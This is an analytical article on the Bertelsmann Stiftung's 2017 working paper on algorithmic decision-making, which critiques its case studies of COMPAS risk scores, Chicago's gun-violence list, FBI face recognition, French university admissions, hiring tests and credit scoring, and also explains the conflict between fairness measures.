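# "When Machines Judge People": the Bertelsmann Stiftung's 2017 case studies of algorithmic decision-making

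## The working paper, its authors and its basic terms

In May 2017 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in the German town of Gütersloh, published *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten* by Konrad Lischka and Anita Klingel, a working paper about software that scores, ranks or sorts people. The paper covers nine systems, including one that predicts which defendants will reoffend and one that rejects job applicants before anyone has read their applications. Some of the nine sort places rather than people. Lischka and Klingel draw from each system one requirement for designing such software better. The paper was the first in the discussion paper series "Impuls Algorithmenethik", part of the project "Ethics of Algorithms", which ran until 2022.

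The imprint of the English version, *When Machines Judge People*, also gives May 2017, but the foundation's catalogue gives its publication date as 10 July 2017. The German text is more reliable. Its chapter on courts assumes, for the sake of an example, that judges tend to choose prison when the software predicts a high risk. The English version reads "It is accepted that judges tend to prefer imprisonment", which presents the assumption as an established fact. The English chapter on burglary forecasts also contains a German error message from the word processor about a missing cross-reference.

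### The authors and the foundation

According to the biographical note in Krüger and Lischka's *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* (2018), a later paper in the series, Lischka was chief editor of the magazine *bücher* and deputy head of the internet section at the news site Spiegel Online, then worked in digital policy at the state chancellery of North Rhine-Westphalia. Lischka joined the foundation in 2016 and later led the Ethics of Algorithms project. According to a speaker's biography from the Creative Bureaucracy Festival, Klingel worked for the foundation as a board adviser on education, digitalisation and integration, and moved in February 2021 to PD, a public-sector consultancy, where Klingel leads the AI team. Before that move, Klingel did more work for the project, including a 2019 paper on health apps with Carla Hustedt, which is listed on the author page reframe[Tech]'s *Anita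 Klingel*.

Lischka was an author and shared responsibility for the content with a colleague, Ralph Müller-Eiselt. The two also signed the preface, which mentions no outside reviewers, whereas the preface to the 2018 paper includes thanks to six.

Reinhard Mohn, who ran the media company Bertelsmann, set up the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 1977. It is an "operating" foundation, meaning that it runs its own projects. It spent €90.2 million in 2017, according to a preliminary figure (Bertelsmann Stiftung 2018). Much of its money comes from the company. In 1993 Mohn transferred a large part of his capital share to the foundation. According to Bertelsmann's *Shareholder Structure*, a group of foundations that includes the Bertelsmann Stiftung now indirectly holds 80.9 percent of the company's capital, and the Mohn family holds the other 19.1 percent. A separate company, Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft,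 controls all the voting rights and is tasked with looking after the interests of both the foundations and the family.

Bertelsmann also owned a credit bureau in 2017, infoscore, which was part of its subsidiary Arvato. A credit bureau collects data on people's debts and payments and sells estimates of how likely they are to pay. In a data protection notice, infoscore Consumer Data says that it calculates scores and gives them to business partners who want to judge a person's creditworthiness. Ireland's Competition Authority (2017) records a takeover that Bertelsmann attempted through arvato infoscore in April 2013, and Bertelsmann's *Combined Management Report* for 2017 still lists Financial Solutions among Arvato's businesses. Experian (2020) agreed to buy a majority of Arvato's credit-risk division in May 2020 and described it as the second-largest credit bureau in Germany. Bertelsmann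 kept 40 percent, according to the European Commission's merger notice *M.9782*. Experian is one of the three American bureaus in the working paper's chapter on credit scoring.

In that chapter's short passage on Germany, Lischka and Klingel name one bureau, Schufa, because the passage is largely about a 2014 Federal Supreme Court ruling on a Schufa score. They mention neither infoscore nor the foundation's stake in its owner, though a reader of a chapter on the misuse of credit scores would want to know about both. The chapter is still critical of the credit-scoring business, so there is no visible sign that the connection softened it. The foundation described itself as "independent and non-partisan" in a profile for the Anna Lindh Foundation with figures from 2005. The same profile lists income from its Bertelsmann holdings as its main source of project funding. Bertelsmann also calls the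 foundation independent on its shareholder page.

### Algorithmic decision-making and participation

Lischka and Klingel use the term "algorithmic decision-making", or ADM, from the first page without formally defining it. The term means using software to make or prepare decisions, from collecting the data to acting on the result. Vieth and Wagner (2017) specify in *Calculated participation*, the second paper in the series, published a month later, that ADM includes recommendations as well as decisions. A judge who reads a risk score and then makes his or her own decision is therefore still part of ADM.

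Krüger and Lischka define an "ADM process" as the algorithmic system together with its place in society: the office routines around it, the staff who act on its output, the people who evaluate it, and the ways people can complain. Lischka and Klingel (2017) also call this the "socio-informatic process". They need a term broader than "software" because several of their cases went wrong outside the code.

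The standard throughout is participation, in German *Teilhabe*. Vieth and Wagner define it as equal inclusion in political decisions and fair inclusion in social, cultural and economic life, including housing, health care, schooling and work. By this standard, a system can be fast, cheap and accurate and still do harm if it leaves some people with a smaller share in these things than they had before.

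Credit scoring illustrates how the terms fit together. Software turns records of a person's loans and repayments into a number, which a lender uses, perhaps along with the applicant's income and job, to decide whether to grant a loan and at what price. These steps are the ADM. The ADM process also includes the bureau that sells the score, the law governing what data the bureau may use, and the applicant's chances of finding and correcting a mistake in the file. The result directly affects participation, since people need credit to buy a car or a house.

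A spell-checker also decides automatically which spelling is right, but it only evaluates words and does not affect the writer's prospects. Lischka and Klingel use this contrast in their conclusion to argue that what society demands of a system should depend on how the system can affect people's lives. Vieth and Wagner turned this idea into a scheme that scores a system's potential impact on participation. It gives zero to any system that does not evaluate people, and they use spell-checking as an example.

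The same type of software can fall on either side of this boundary, though. In the chapter on credit, Lischka and Klingel report that ZestFinance, an American company that builds credit models, considered whether applicants used proper spelling on the loan form. The spelling check then becomes part of a judgment about the person, which may put someone with a writing disability at a disadvantage.

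Systems like these have little in common with the AI of science fiction, which Lischka and Müller-Eiselt set aside in the preface. Their examples are HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Wintermute, from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. They write that people expect AI to have intentions and consciousness, and that this may be why institutions could score people for years without much public debate, but this is a guess for which they cite no survey. A stronger, practical reason to leave out machines like HAL is that in 2017 they existed only in books and films, while programs built for one narrow task were already affecting prison terms, loans and university places. Whether such a program is fair, and whether anyone can check or correct it, does not depend on its having a mind.

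### Nine cases in a common format

Five of the nine cases are entirely American, and a sixth, on personality tests for job applicants, is mostly American. The other three cover satellite maps of poverty in five African countries, university admissions in France, and burglary forecasts that police used in several countries, including Germany.

Each chapter opens with a short summary, then describes the system's output, the data and decision logic (the inputs and how the software turns them into the output), the consequences for the people concerned, the available evaluations, and the opportunities and risks. Five chapters close with the situation in Germany. Lischka and Klingel chose this layout to examine the whole process and not only the technology. It also makes missing information easy to spot. They often have to report under "data and decision logic" that the operator keeps the method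 secret, and under "evaluation" that no independent study exists.

"When Machines Judge People" draws on journalism, government audits, company manuals, court documents and academic studies, and contains no original data. The strength of the evidence varies considerably from case to case. The chapter on the FBI's face recognition draws on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for the US Congress. The chapter on job applicants relies heavily on one 2014 *Wall Street Journal* article and the writings of Cathy O'Neil, a prominent critic of such systems.

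Each case stands for one "need for action" (*Handlungsbedarf*):

| Need for action | Case | The problem behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure falsifiability | Predictions of reoffending in US courts | Only some kinds of wrong prediction ever come to light |
| Ensure proper use | Chicago police list of people at risk of involvement in shootings | An institution uses predictions for something the developers did not intend |
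| Identify an appropriate logic model | Predictions of lead poisoning in Chicago | Greater efficiency hides the question of whether the remedy is the right one |
| Make concepts properly measurable | Poverty maps from satellite images | Ideas such as poverty are hard to turn into numbers |
| Ensure comprehensive evaluation | Face recognition at the FBI | Use spreads before anyone has examined or debated the consequences |
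| Ensure diversity of ADM processes | Online personality tests for job applicants | A few products dominate a field and people cannot avoid them |
| Facilitate verifiability | University admissions in France | Secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether the system is fair |
| Consider social interdependencies | Burglary forecasts by location | The effects depend on how police, offenders and others react |
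| Prevent misuse | Credit scoring in the US | Others use an easily available score for unsuitable purposes |

Two of these, proper use and the prevention of misuse, are closely related. Lischka and Klingel distinguish them by intent. The Chicago police lacked the staff for the planned preventive work and used the list as an investigative tool instead, while companies that use credit scores for other purposes do so deliberately. The German table describes this misuse of credit scores as *Zweckentfremdung*, diversion from a purpose. A year later, Krüger and Lischka used the same word for the Chicago list, so the distinction no longer held.

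### Germany in 2017 and the argument for acting early

Lischka and Müller-Eiselt make the paper's political argument in the preface. They say Germany could learn from the United States, where ADM was further along. German courts used no risk predictions, only seven airports used automated face recognition in border control, and few large companies let software pre-select job applicants. German society could therefore still determine how it wanted to use algorithms. In some areas, they add, it should also discuss whether to use them at all. They give the example of solidarity, arguing that where a society has decided to share a risk among everyone, ADM must not shift that risk back to individuals. Vieth and Wagner apply this to public health insurance, where people would no longer pay only according to their means if algorithms set part of each person's contribution by individual factors.

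The figure for job applicants comes from a 2016 survey by Eckhardt and colleagues. Lischka and Klingel quote it in the chapter on personality tests, where "6.0 percent of the 1,000 largest German companies" were using computer-controlled selection. The preface changes this to "only 60 of the 1000 largest companies", and the German preface has the same number. A survey percentage is normally a share of the companies that answered, and Lischka and Klingel do not say how many did, so the quoted result supports "about 6 percent" but not a count of 60. If 200 companies had answered, for example, the survey would have found 12 users, and the other 48 would be an extrapolation.

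In the same survey, by contrast, four in ten of the job seekers and other career-minded people questioned said they had encountered automated selection at least once. Both results can be right, since one person may apply to many employers and a large employer deals with many applicants. The second result is a better guide to how many people the software had already judged, but it appears only in the chapter.

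Other chapters also cast doubt on the idea that Germany had time to spare. Lischka and Klingel count 14 German pilot projects and tests of location-based crime prediction, and report plans to test face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station. Credit scoring was already established and had its own section in the data protection act, and the Federal Supreme Court had ruled three years earlier that Schufa could keep its formula secret. The argument for acting early was therefore sound for the courts, where nothing was yet in place, but it came late for credit scoring.

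### The limits of the design

Lischka and Klingel do not state a rule for choosing their nine cases. They note that they could analyse the opportunities and risks only because outsiders, including journalists, auditors and a student organisation, had spent time and money investigating. This suggests that the selection favours systems that had already drawn critical attention, though the lead-poisoning model and the poverty maps, which were not yet in routine use, do not fit that description. The nine cases cannot show how common the failures they describe are among ADM processes in general.

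One case per lesson cannot establish that an error is "typical", as Lischka and Klingel call each of theirs. They concede that the shortcomings often occur together in practice and that they separated them for clarity. The personality tests, for example, illustrate a lack of diversity, but they suffer just as badly from the lack of falsifiability that the court case illustrates. The preface calls the paper a "first preliminary state" (*Zwischenstand*) of the discussion, and the foundation released it under a free licence so that others could use it in workshops or build on it.

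## Finding wrong decisions: falsifiability, evaluation, verifiability and diversity

Four of the nine needs for action deal with whether anyone finds wrong decisions and what happens to the person affected if nobody does. A process is falsifiable if later events reveal every kind of wrong prediction it makes. Evaluation means looking for errors and side effects before a system goes into use and while it runs. A process is verifiable if independent outsiders can examine how it decides. Diversity means that a field has several different processes, so that someone misjudged by one can still succeed with another.

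A process can have one of these qualities without the others. A court could publish every line of a risk formula and still jail everyone with a high score. The formula would be verifiable, but nobody could tell which prisoners would have committed no crime if released. COMPAS, the program in Lischka and Klingel's chapter on courts, is hard to verify because its maker keeps the formula secret, but reporters were still able to count many of its mistakes.

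### Risk scores in US courts

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, turns the answers to 137 questions into risk scores from 1 to 10. Some answers come from criminal records and others from the defendant, who must say, for example, how many friends take drugs and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. The score ranks the defendant against 7,381 offenders whom US prisons assessed in 2004 and 2005, so a 10 means that the defendant ranks with the riskiest tenth of that group and does not give a probability.

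Lischka and Klingel ask what happens if judges tend to choose prison when the score is high. They describe one feedback loop, but it contains two separate mechanisms. First, imprisonment keeps anyone from testing the prediction, so if the person would have stayed law-abiding, the false positive is never recorded. Second, prison changes the person, who makes criminal contacts there and reoffends after release, which adds a false confirmation of the score to the data.

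The remedies differ too. To close the gap, courts would have to release some people with high scores, as they would under Lischka and Klingel's suggestion of parole with intensive supervision. Measuring the effect of prison requires comparing similar offenders who did and did not go to prison, and the chapter contains no such comparison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) offers some support for the idea that prison can increase reoffending. It cites an American Bar Association warning that placing low-risk offenders among riskier ones may make them more likely to reoffend, which would apply to people with falsely high scores because they are low-risk.

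The chapter's main evidence comes from a place where false positives were fairly easy to see. The newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced a new charge within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts 7,214 people. Of the 3,317 with a medium or high score, 2,035 reoffended and 1,282 did not. Those 1,282 people were able to disprove their scores because Broward used the scores for release before trial and not for sentencing, and the judge who oversaw most of those hearings said in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. The study is good evidence of the score's errors, but not of the lack of falsifiability that the chapter uses it to illustrate.

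Lischka and Klingel call the resulting hit rate of 61 percent "slightly better than chance", which understates it. About 45 percent of everyone in the sample reoffended, so a random pick would have been right 45 percent of the time. Among people with low scores, 31 percent reoffended. The score does provide some information about who will reoffend, but not much for a decision about someone's freedom.

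*When Machines Judge People* uses Eric Loomis as its example of a defendant whose score influenced his sentence, but it gets the details wrong. It says that Loomis pleaded guilty to resisting arrest and received eight years. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, he admitted attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent, and was sentenced to six years in prison and five under supervision. The report's source for the eight years is Angwin and colleagues, who gave eight years and six months. A later ProPublica article, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), explains that two and a half of those years were for a parole violation.

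The working paper also omits the court's ruling, issued ten months before the paper appeared. The judges allowed sentencing courts to consider a COMPAS score, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They also required written warnings with every score, including that the formula was secret, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that a score identifies high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely, which suggests that such warnings are hard to follow.

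Loomis is a weak example, because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Angwin and colleagues give a better one, which Lischka and Klingel don't mention. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. A judge who had seen Zilly's scores imposed two years in state prison instead. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said Zilly would probably have received that without COMPAS.

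The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections still uses COMPAS. Its fiscal year 2025 report describes an assessment at intake that influences which programmes people enter and how officers supervise them.

Lischka and Klingel weigh these risks against the inconsistency of human judges. They cite a 2011 study by Danziger and colleagues of 1,112 Israeli parole rulings, in which prisoners did better at the start of the day and after food breaks. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in the same journal that year that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect remained after they accounted for this. Favourable rulings also take longer, and in 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that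 part of the effect could arise if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break. Human judges may well be inconsistent, but this study is weak evidence of how much, and the chapter cites it without these objections, which were already in print.

### Why two fair-sounding measures collide

ProPublica's best-known finding concerns race. The percentages below follow from its counts, with medium and high scores together as "flagged":

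| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate, in the second row, is almost twice as high for black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the last row, where the groups are nearly equal. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, whom Lischka and Klingel quote, made a similar defence, arguing that the differences "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". Their mention of the justice system weakens their defence, because new charges also depend on whom the police watch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both ProPublica and Northpointe were right, because they had measured different things.

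The table is easy to misread. Among the people whom COMPAS flagged, 37 percent of the black defendants and 41 percent of the white defendants stayed law-abiding, so the share was slightly higher for white defendants. Kolleck and Orwat (2020), in *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen*, a background paper from the German parliament's technology assessment office, report that 45 percent of the black people and 24 percent of the white people in the high-risk group stayed law-abiding. Those figures are actually the shares of black and white defendants who were flagged among those who did not reoffend.

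An example with invented numbers illustrates the conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in group A and 250 in group B will reoffend. In each group, a "high risk" label catches 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people with the label do reoffend. In group A, the label goes to 500 people, of whom 300 will reoffend and 200 will not. Those 200 are among the 500 people in the group who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40 percent. In group B, the label goes to 250 people, of whom 150 will reoffend and 100 will not. Since 750 people in this group will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 13 percent.

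The label works equally well in both groups by two reasonable standards, and an innocent member of group A is still three times as likely to get it. Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 proof shows why. Write p for the base rate, v for the share of labelled people who reoffend, and c for the share of reoffenders whom the label catches. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

If v and c are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the label is never wrong. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a corresponding result for risk scores, which avoid the conflict only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

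Lischka and Klingel describe the choice more loosely. They ask whether it is fair that black people tend to receive higher predictions because more of them reoffend, or whether it is fair if black and white people who do not reoffend end up in the same risk category. As stated, these definitions can both be met, although Lischka and Klingel write that "Both fairness definitions are mutually exclusive". Suppose the label catches 60 percent of reoffenders in both groups and wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone else. It now goes to 400 people in group A and 300 in group B, so group A receives higher predictions, while people who do not reoffend are equally likely to be flagged in either group. But the label is right for 75 percent of those who get it in group A and only 50 percent in group B, so a judge would have to know the defendant's group to know what "high risk" means.

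Their political conclusion still holds after the correction. Someone has to choose which of these quantities should be equal, and it should not be a handful of developers. Scholars also disagree about which to choose. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Megan Stevenson, who wrote in 2018 that most researchers do not use false positive rates to measure racial bias. That may be true, but the false positive rate is still the figure that matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended.

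The rarer the predicted event, the more often a high-risk label is wrong, even within a single group. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies COMPAS's predictive strength for violent crime to rarer events. At a base rate of 17.3 percent, as in the Broward data, 47 percent of people labelled high-risk would go on to commit a violent offence, but at a base rate of 5 percent, only 18 percent would.

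### Face recognition at the FBI

Outsiders evaluated COMPAS, which courts should have done before using it. The FBI did test its face recognition software, but only narrowly. Police send the FBI a photograph of an unknown suspect, and the software returns a list of 2 to 50 people who resemble the picture. By 2016 it could search 411 million images, many from driving licences and visa applications. Normally one of 29 FBI analysts would cut the list down to one or two names, but police in seven states could search directly, with no guarantee of this check.

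The FBI wanted the right person to be on the list in 85 percent of searches and measured 86 percent. Citing the Government Accountability Office's 2016 audit, Lischka and Klingel point out that the FBI tested only lists of 50, although the default was 20. A shorter list is the top part of a longer one, so it can't contain the right person more often, and 86 percent is therefore the best case. They add that the test assumed the person was in the database, and if the person isn't, every name on the list is wrong.

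The FBI did not measure false matches, arguing that the lists contained only possible leads and so could not produce a false positive. But a hundred searches with lists of 50 return 5,000 names, of which about 86 are right. Investigators may look into the others, and Lischka and Klingel mention house searches and requests for bank data as possible consequences. The burden falls more heavily on black people, because the criminal part of the database contains more pictures of them than of white people.

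Their chapter is less careful about the number of people in the system. It gives the number as 64 million Americans, about a fifth of the population, and then says that half of all citizens have been through algorithmic face recognition. The second figure comes from a Georgetown study by Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle and refers to American adults in all police face recognition networks, not only the FBI's.

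Later work filled some of the gaps. Kolleck and Orwat summarise comparisons of commercial systems in the US, which found that the systems misidentified women and people with dark skin most often. The number of photographs the FBI could access also grew, and the Government Accountability Office put it at 641 million in 2019. In 2023 the office reported that the FBI and six other agencies had started to use outside face recognition services without first requiring staff to train in them. Lischka and Klingel had asked for evaluation that continues after a system is in place, but this evidence suggests that the FBI's use of face recognition still outpaced such evaluation.

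### University places in France

Reporters could check COMPAS without its code because they had the scores and could look up what people did next. *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* (Krafft and Zweig 2018) uses the same data to examine the quality figure of 70 percent that Northpointe advertised. If each person who reoffends is paired with each person who does not, the figure is the share of pairs in which the reoffender has the higher score. In the paper's invented example, 10 of 100 people reoffend and the software orders 70 percent of the pairs correctly, yet only two of the ten people with the highest scores are reoffenders. The advertised figure measures how well the software chooses between two defendants, which a judge never has to do.

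This kind of check needs a right answer to compare each decision with. Nobody can look up later which school-leaver should have had a place to study law, so outsiders need the rules themselves to check a system that allocates places. France used such a system, Admission Post-Bac (APB), from 2009. In 2015 it handled about 740,000 pupils, and 60 percent got their first choice.

Pupils listed up to 24 courses in order of preference. If a course had too many applicants, APB first gave priority to those from the local school district, the *académie*. It then sorted applicants by the course's relative rank, meaning its position on the pupil's list after removing all courses with enough places, and then by its absolute rank, meaning its position on the full list. If a pupil put law in Paris third, behind two courses with enough places, it had a relative rank of one and an absolute rank of three.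 A lottery decided between applicants who were still tied.

The student organisation Droits des lycéens asked for the code in January 2016. The education ministry published a diagram in June, which nobody could check, and in October mailed a paper copy of the code without explaining the variables. The students put it online and asked volunteers for help. The rule about the *académie* mattered most. The sociologist Leïla Frouillou found that pupils from Créteil and Versailles, near Paris, had far better chances at the elite universities there than pupils from Marseille or Lyon, whatever their grades. Housing around Paris is expensive, so residence acted as a proxy for wealth.

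Lischka and Klingel think publishing how a process works can encourage people to game it, and suggest that independent experts might examine it without full publication. Krafft and Zweig give the strong example of Google, whose founders published their method for ranking websites in 1998. Companies then built networks of fake links to climb the results. In France, however, APB rewarded tactical choices whether or not its code was public, because it used a pupil's own ranking to decide who had priority. Frouillou was already describing families who moved to a better district, or paid for preparatory courses outside APB, before the ministry released the code, so secrecy mainly kept the tactics from less informed families.

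France replaced APB in 2018 with Parcoursup, which still handles admissions in 2026. Applicants name up to ten choices without ranking them, which removes the old reason to misstate a preference. Each course then ranks its own applicants. The ministry published the code of the national part, but universities now did the decisive sorting, some with their own formulas. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council ruled that institutions must disclose, after each round, the criteria they applied and how far they relied on algorithms. The students had won access to one central program, but within two years verifying admissions decisions meant examining how thousands of courses ranked their applicants.

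### Personality tests for job applicants

A pupil could hardly avoid APB because the state ran it. In the American low-wage labour market, private employers made online personality tests similarly hard to avoid, without any central decision. Kyle Behm, an engineering student who had received treatment for bipolar disorder, applied for minimum-wage jobs in shops and fast-food restaurants. Seven employers rejected him after similar tests, which asked about things like changes of mood during the day. After Behm's father contacted the companies, most of them offered him a job if he promised not to sue.

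A suitable applicant is more likely to be rejected by every employer if they all use the same test. Suppose each employer's test wrongly rejects one in ten suitable applicants. If seven employers use tests whose errors are independent, the chance that all seven reject the same suitable person is one in ten million. If all seven use the same test, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's decisions are as accurate as before, but a tenth of suitable applicants can't get a job at any of the seven.

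Lischka and Klingel recommend a wider range of procedures, which helps only if the procedures make different mistakes. Behm's tests were "similar", not necessarily identical, but seven suppliers who all ask about mood swings may well reject the same people. Employers also have little reason to look for wrong rejections, because in low-wage work these cost them almost nothing. As Cathy O'Neil points out, if Behm had become a manager elsewhere, none of the seven would have gone back to ask why its test had failed. The lack of diversity and the lack of falsifiability therefore make each other worse.

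Later research supports the concern. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers who all adopt the same algorithm can hire worse people overall, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. In experiments, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that models with shared training data tend to fail the same individuals, so using systems sold under different brand names does not guarantee diversity.

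The chapter's figures are less well supported than its argument. It opens with the claim that 60 to 70 percent of applicants in the UK and the United States go through automated tests. The preface changes this to a claim that software evaluates "up to 70 percent" of applicants before a person sees their documents. Both draw on a *Wall Street Journal* article that gives an estimate by Josh Bersin, a consultant at Deloitte. His estimate covers only the United States and includes tests of skills and cognitive ability. The chapter also cites O'Neil for the claim that machines alone assess 72 percent of applications, but O'Neil's figure is for résumés that no human reads, so it concerns a different kind of software. One test provider in the same chapter puts automatic rejections at around 30 percent.

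Lischka and Klingel also cite "a meta-analysis of 7,000 publications" by Morgeson and colleagues (2007) as showing that personality tests reveal very little about performance at work. That article grew out of a panel discussion among former editors of psychology journals, and 7,000 is roughly the number of manuscripts they had reviewed in their careers. It did not statistically pool the results of many studies, as a meta-analysis would. The former editors did doubt the tests, but the working paper presents their view as settled, although other psychologists published replies that used pooled data to defend the tests.

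Behm had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, but Lischka and Klingel thought legal action was a weak remedy because applicants know so little about the tests. A current case may make it a stronger one. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers, and in May 2025 it let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies that its software discriminates. Mobley can challenge the shared system by suing its supplier, whereas Behm's father had to approach companies one by one.

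## Putting predictions to use: purpose, measurement, misuse and side effects

Kyle Behm and Derek Mobley complained that software had wrongly screened them out. The remaining five needs for action matter even when a prediction is right, because the effect of a prediction depends on what people do with it. A list of people in danger of being shot helps them only if someone offers them protection, and a city that knows which homes contain lead paint still has to send someone to remove it.

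### A list of likely victims becomes a list of suspects

The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police put into use in March 2013, estimated a person's risk of being murdered, not of killing someone. It counted the homicide victims who had been arrested with that person, and those who had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with that person. In early tests it gave some people odds thousands of times those of the general public, so the developers capped the multiplier at 500, which is probably where the working paper's scale of 1 to 500 comes from.

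Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The list they studied had 426 names. Lischka and Klingel give about 1,400, a 2016 figure that, according to ABC7 Chicago, refers to the people at the top of a longer list. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) counts 399,412 people with a score by July 2018. Lischka and Klingel therefore apply results from a small first list to a much bigger successor. They also describe the people on the list as previously convicted, but an arrest was enough to get a score. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, although a prevention programme should reach exactly that person.

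In the year after the list appeared, Chicago had 405 homicides, and three of the victims were on the list. Lischka and Klingel correctly conclude that the system missed 99 percent of victims, but the list also identified people in unusual danger. Of the 426 people on it, 0.7 percent were killed, compared with 0.4 percent of the 17,754 other arrestees with a link to a homicide victim and 0.003 percent of residents without a criminal record. Still, 423 of the 426 survived the year. Such false alarms do little harm if the consequence is an offer of help, but a lot if it is police suspicion.

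The police mostly treated the people on the list with suspicion. District commanders received the names with almost no instructions. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the force's management meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. When senior officers did give advice, their suggestions included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer. Most districts just told their officers to contact the people listed. One of the 22 districts sent letters and visited people together with a non-profit that arranges services.

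People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on only nine people. The working paper's heading "more arrests" is an overstatement, since contacts with the police rose significantly but arrests overall did not. The police told the researchers that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Murders were already falling before the list was introduced, and it had no measurable effect on the trend.

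Lischka and Klingel also borrow a calculation from RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016), a commentary on the study. If the list were ten times as accurate and prevention five times as effective, the city would save 21 lives, compared with 468 murders the year before. *Pitfalls* calls this a 5 percent drop, but Lischka and Klingel write "five percentage points", which is a different quantity. 21 out of 468 is about 4.5 percent. The factor of five is also odd, because a list ten times as accurate would contain 30 future victims, and saving 21 of them requires prevention that works 70 percent of the time. The only success rate in the commentary is 30 percent, and five times that would be 150 percent. The conclusion still holds despite the muddled arithmetic, because even saving all 30 would have prevented less than a tenth of the murders.

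The police responded to the evaluation by saying they were already using version 5. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, and the scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. All sworn officers could look up the scores. The scores also appeared in arrest reports, and the police sometimes sent them to prosecutors. One commander thought about 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the police's own data identified 16.3 percent as gang members. The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

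The Inspector General's account suggests that the improper use was partly policy and not just a result of understaffing, because a police programme for tougher prosecution of repeat offenders listed the score as one of ten possible criteria. That part was deliberate, which makes it closer to misuse under the working paper's distinction.

A later Chicago programme came closer to the original idea. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 2,456 men, some found by an algorithm and others by outreach workers. The treatment group was offered an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy. The main measure of serious violence did not change significantly. Among the men referred by outreach workers, however, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent and victimisations by 43 percent, mostly among those whom the algorithm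 also rated as high-risk. This is a subgroup result, though the researchers had specified the subgroup in advance. It suggests that a risk score may be useful for prevention if it is combined with a real programme and people who know the neighbourhood.

### Credit scores outside lending

The Chicago police kept to gun violence, but American companies use credit data for decisions unrelated to lending. In 2015 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports calculated that a below-average credit score could add up to $1,301 a year to a car insurance premium, regardless of how the person drove. According to Lischka and Klingel, only California, Hawaii and Massachusetts prohibited the practice. They also cite a 2012 survey in which 47 percent of personnel departments checked the credit of at least some applicants. They call these checks credit ratings, but American employers receive a report of debts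 and payments without the score.

In another survey, one in ten unemployed people said an employer had turned them down because of their credit report. Someone who loses a job may fall behind on bills, and the late payments then make it harder to find the next job.

None of this is necessarily illegal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit files, allows these files to be used for insurance and employment, so "misuse" in the working paper means unsuitable use. Lischka and Klingel think it "more than doubtful" that a credit score indicates anything about accident risk. But the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had already told Congress in 2007 that scores built from credit data do predict how many claims drivers make and how much those claims cost. It also found that black and Hispanic drivers were over-represented among those with low scores.

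The chapter's better objection is that reuse carries a disadvantage from one part of life into another. A careful driver who fell behind on bills during an illness pays more for insurance, even if the insurer's statistics are sound.

Reusing credit reports also spreads their errors. In a 2012 test by the Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports; 26 percent found errors, 21 percent got a correction, and 13 percent received a different score as a result. If an insurer and an employer use the same report, an uncorrected error can harm the person in both decisions.

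The law also has a gap because it protects information about individual consumers. Credit bureaus therefore sell "marketing scores" that summarise the credit data of a household or a block of houses. A company can use these to decide who sees which offer, or whose hotline call to answer last. The bureaus maintain that such a score describes a group and so falls outside the act, though a "group" may be two people at one address. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule to bring more of the trade in personal data under the act, but withdrew it in May 2025. Employer credit checks have met more resistance. Several states restrict them, and New York's governor signed a law banning most of them in December 2025.

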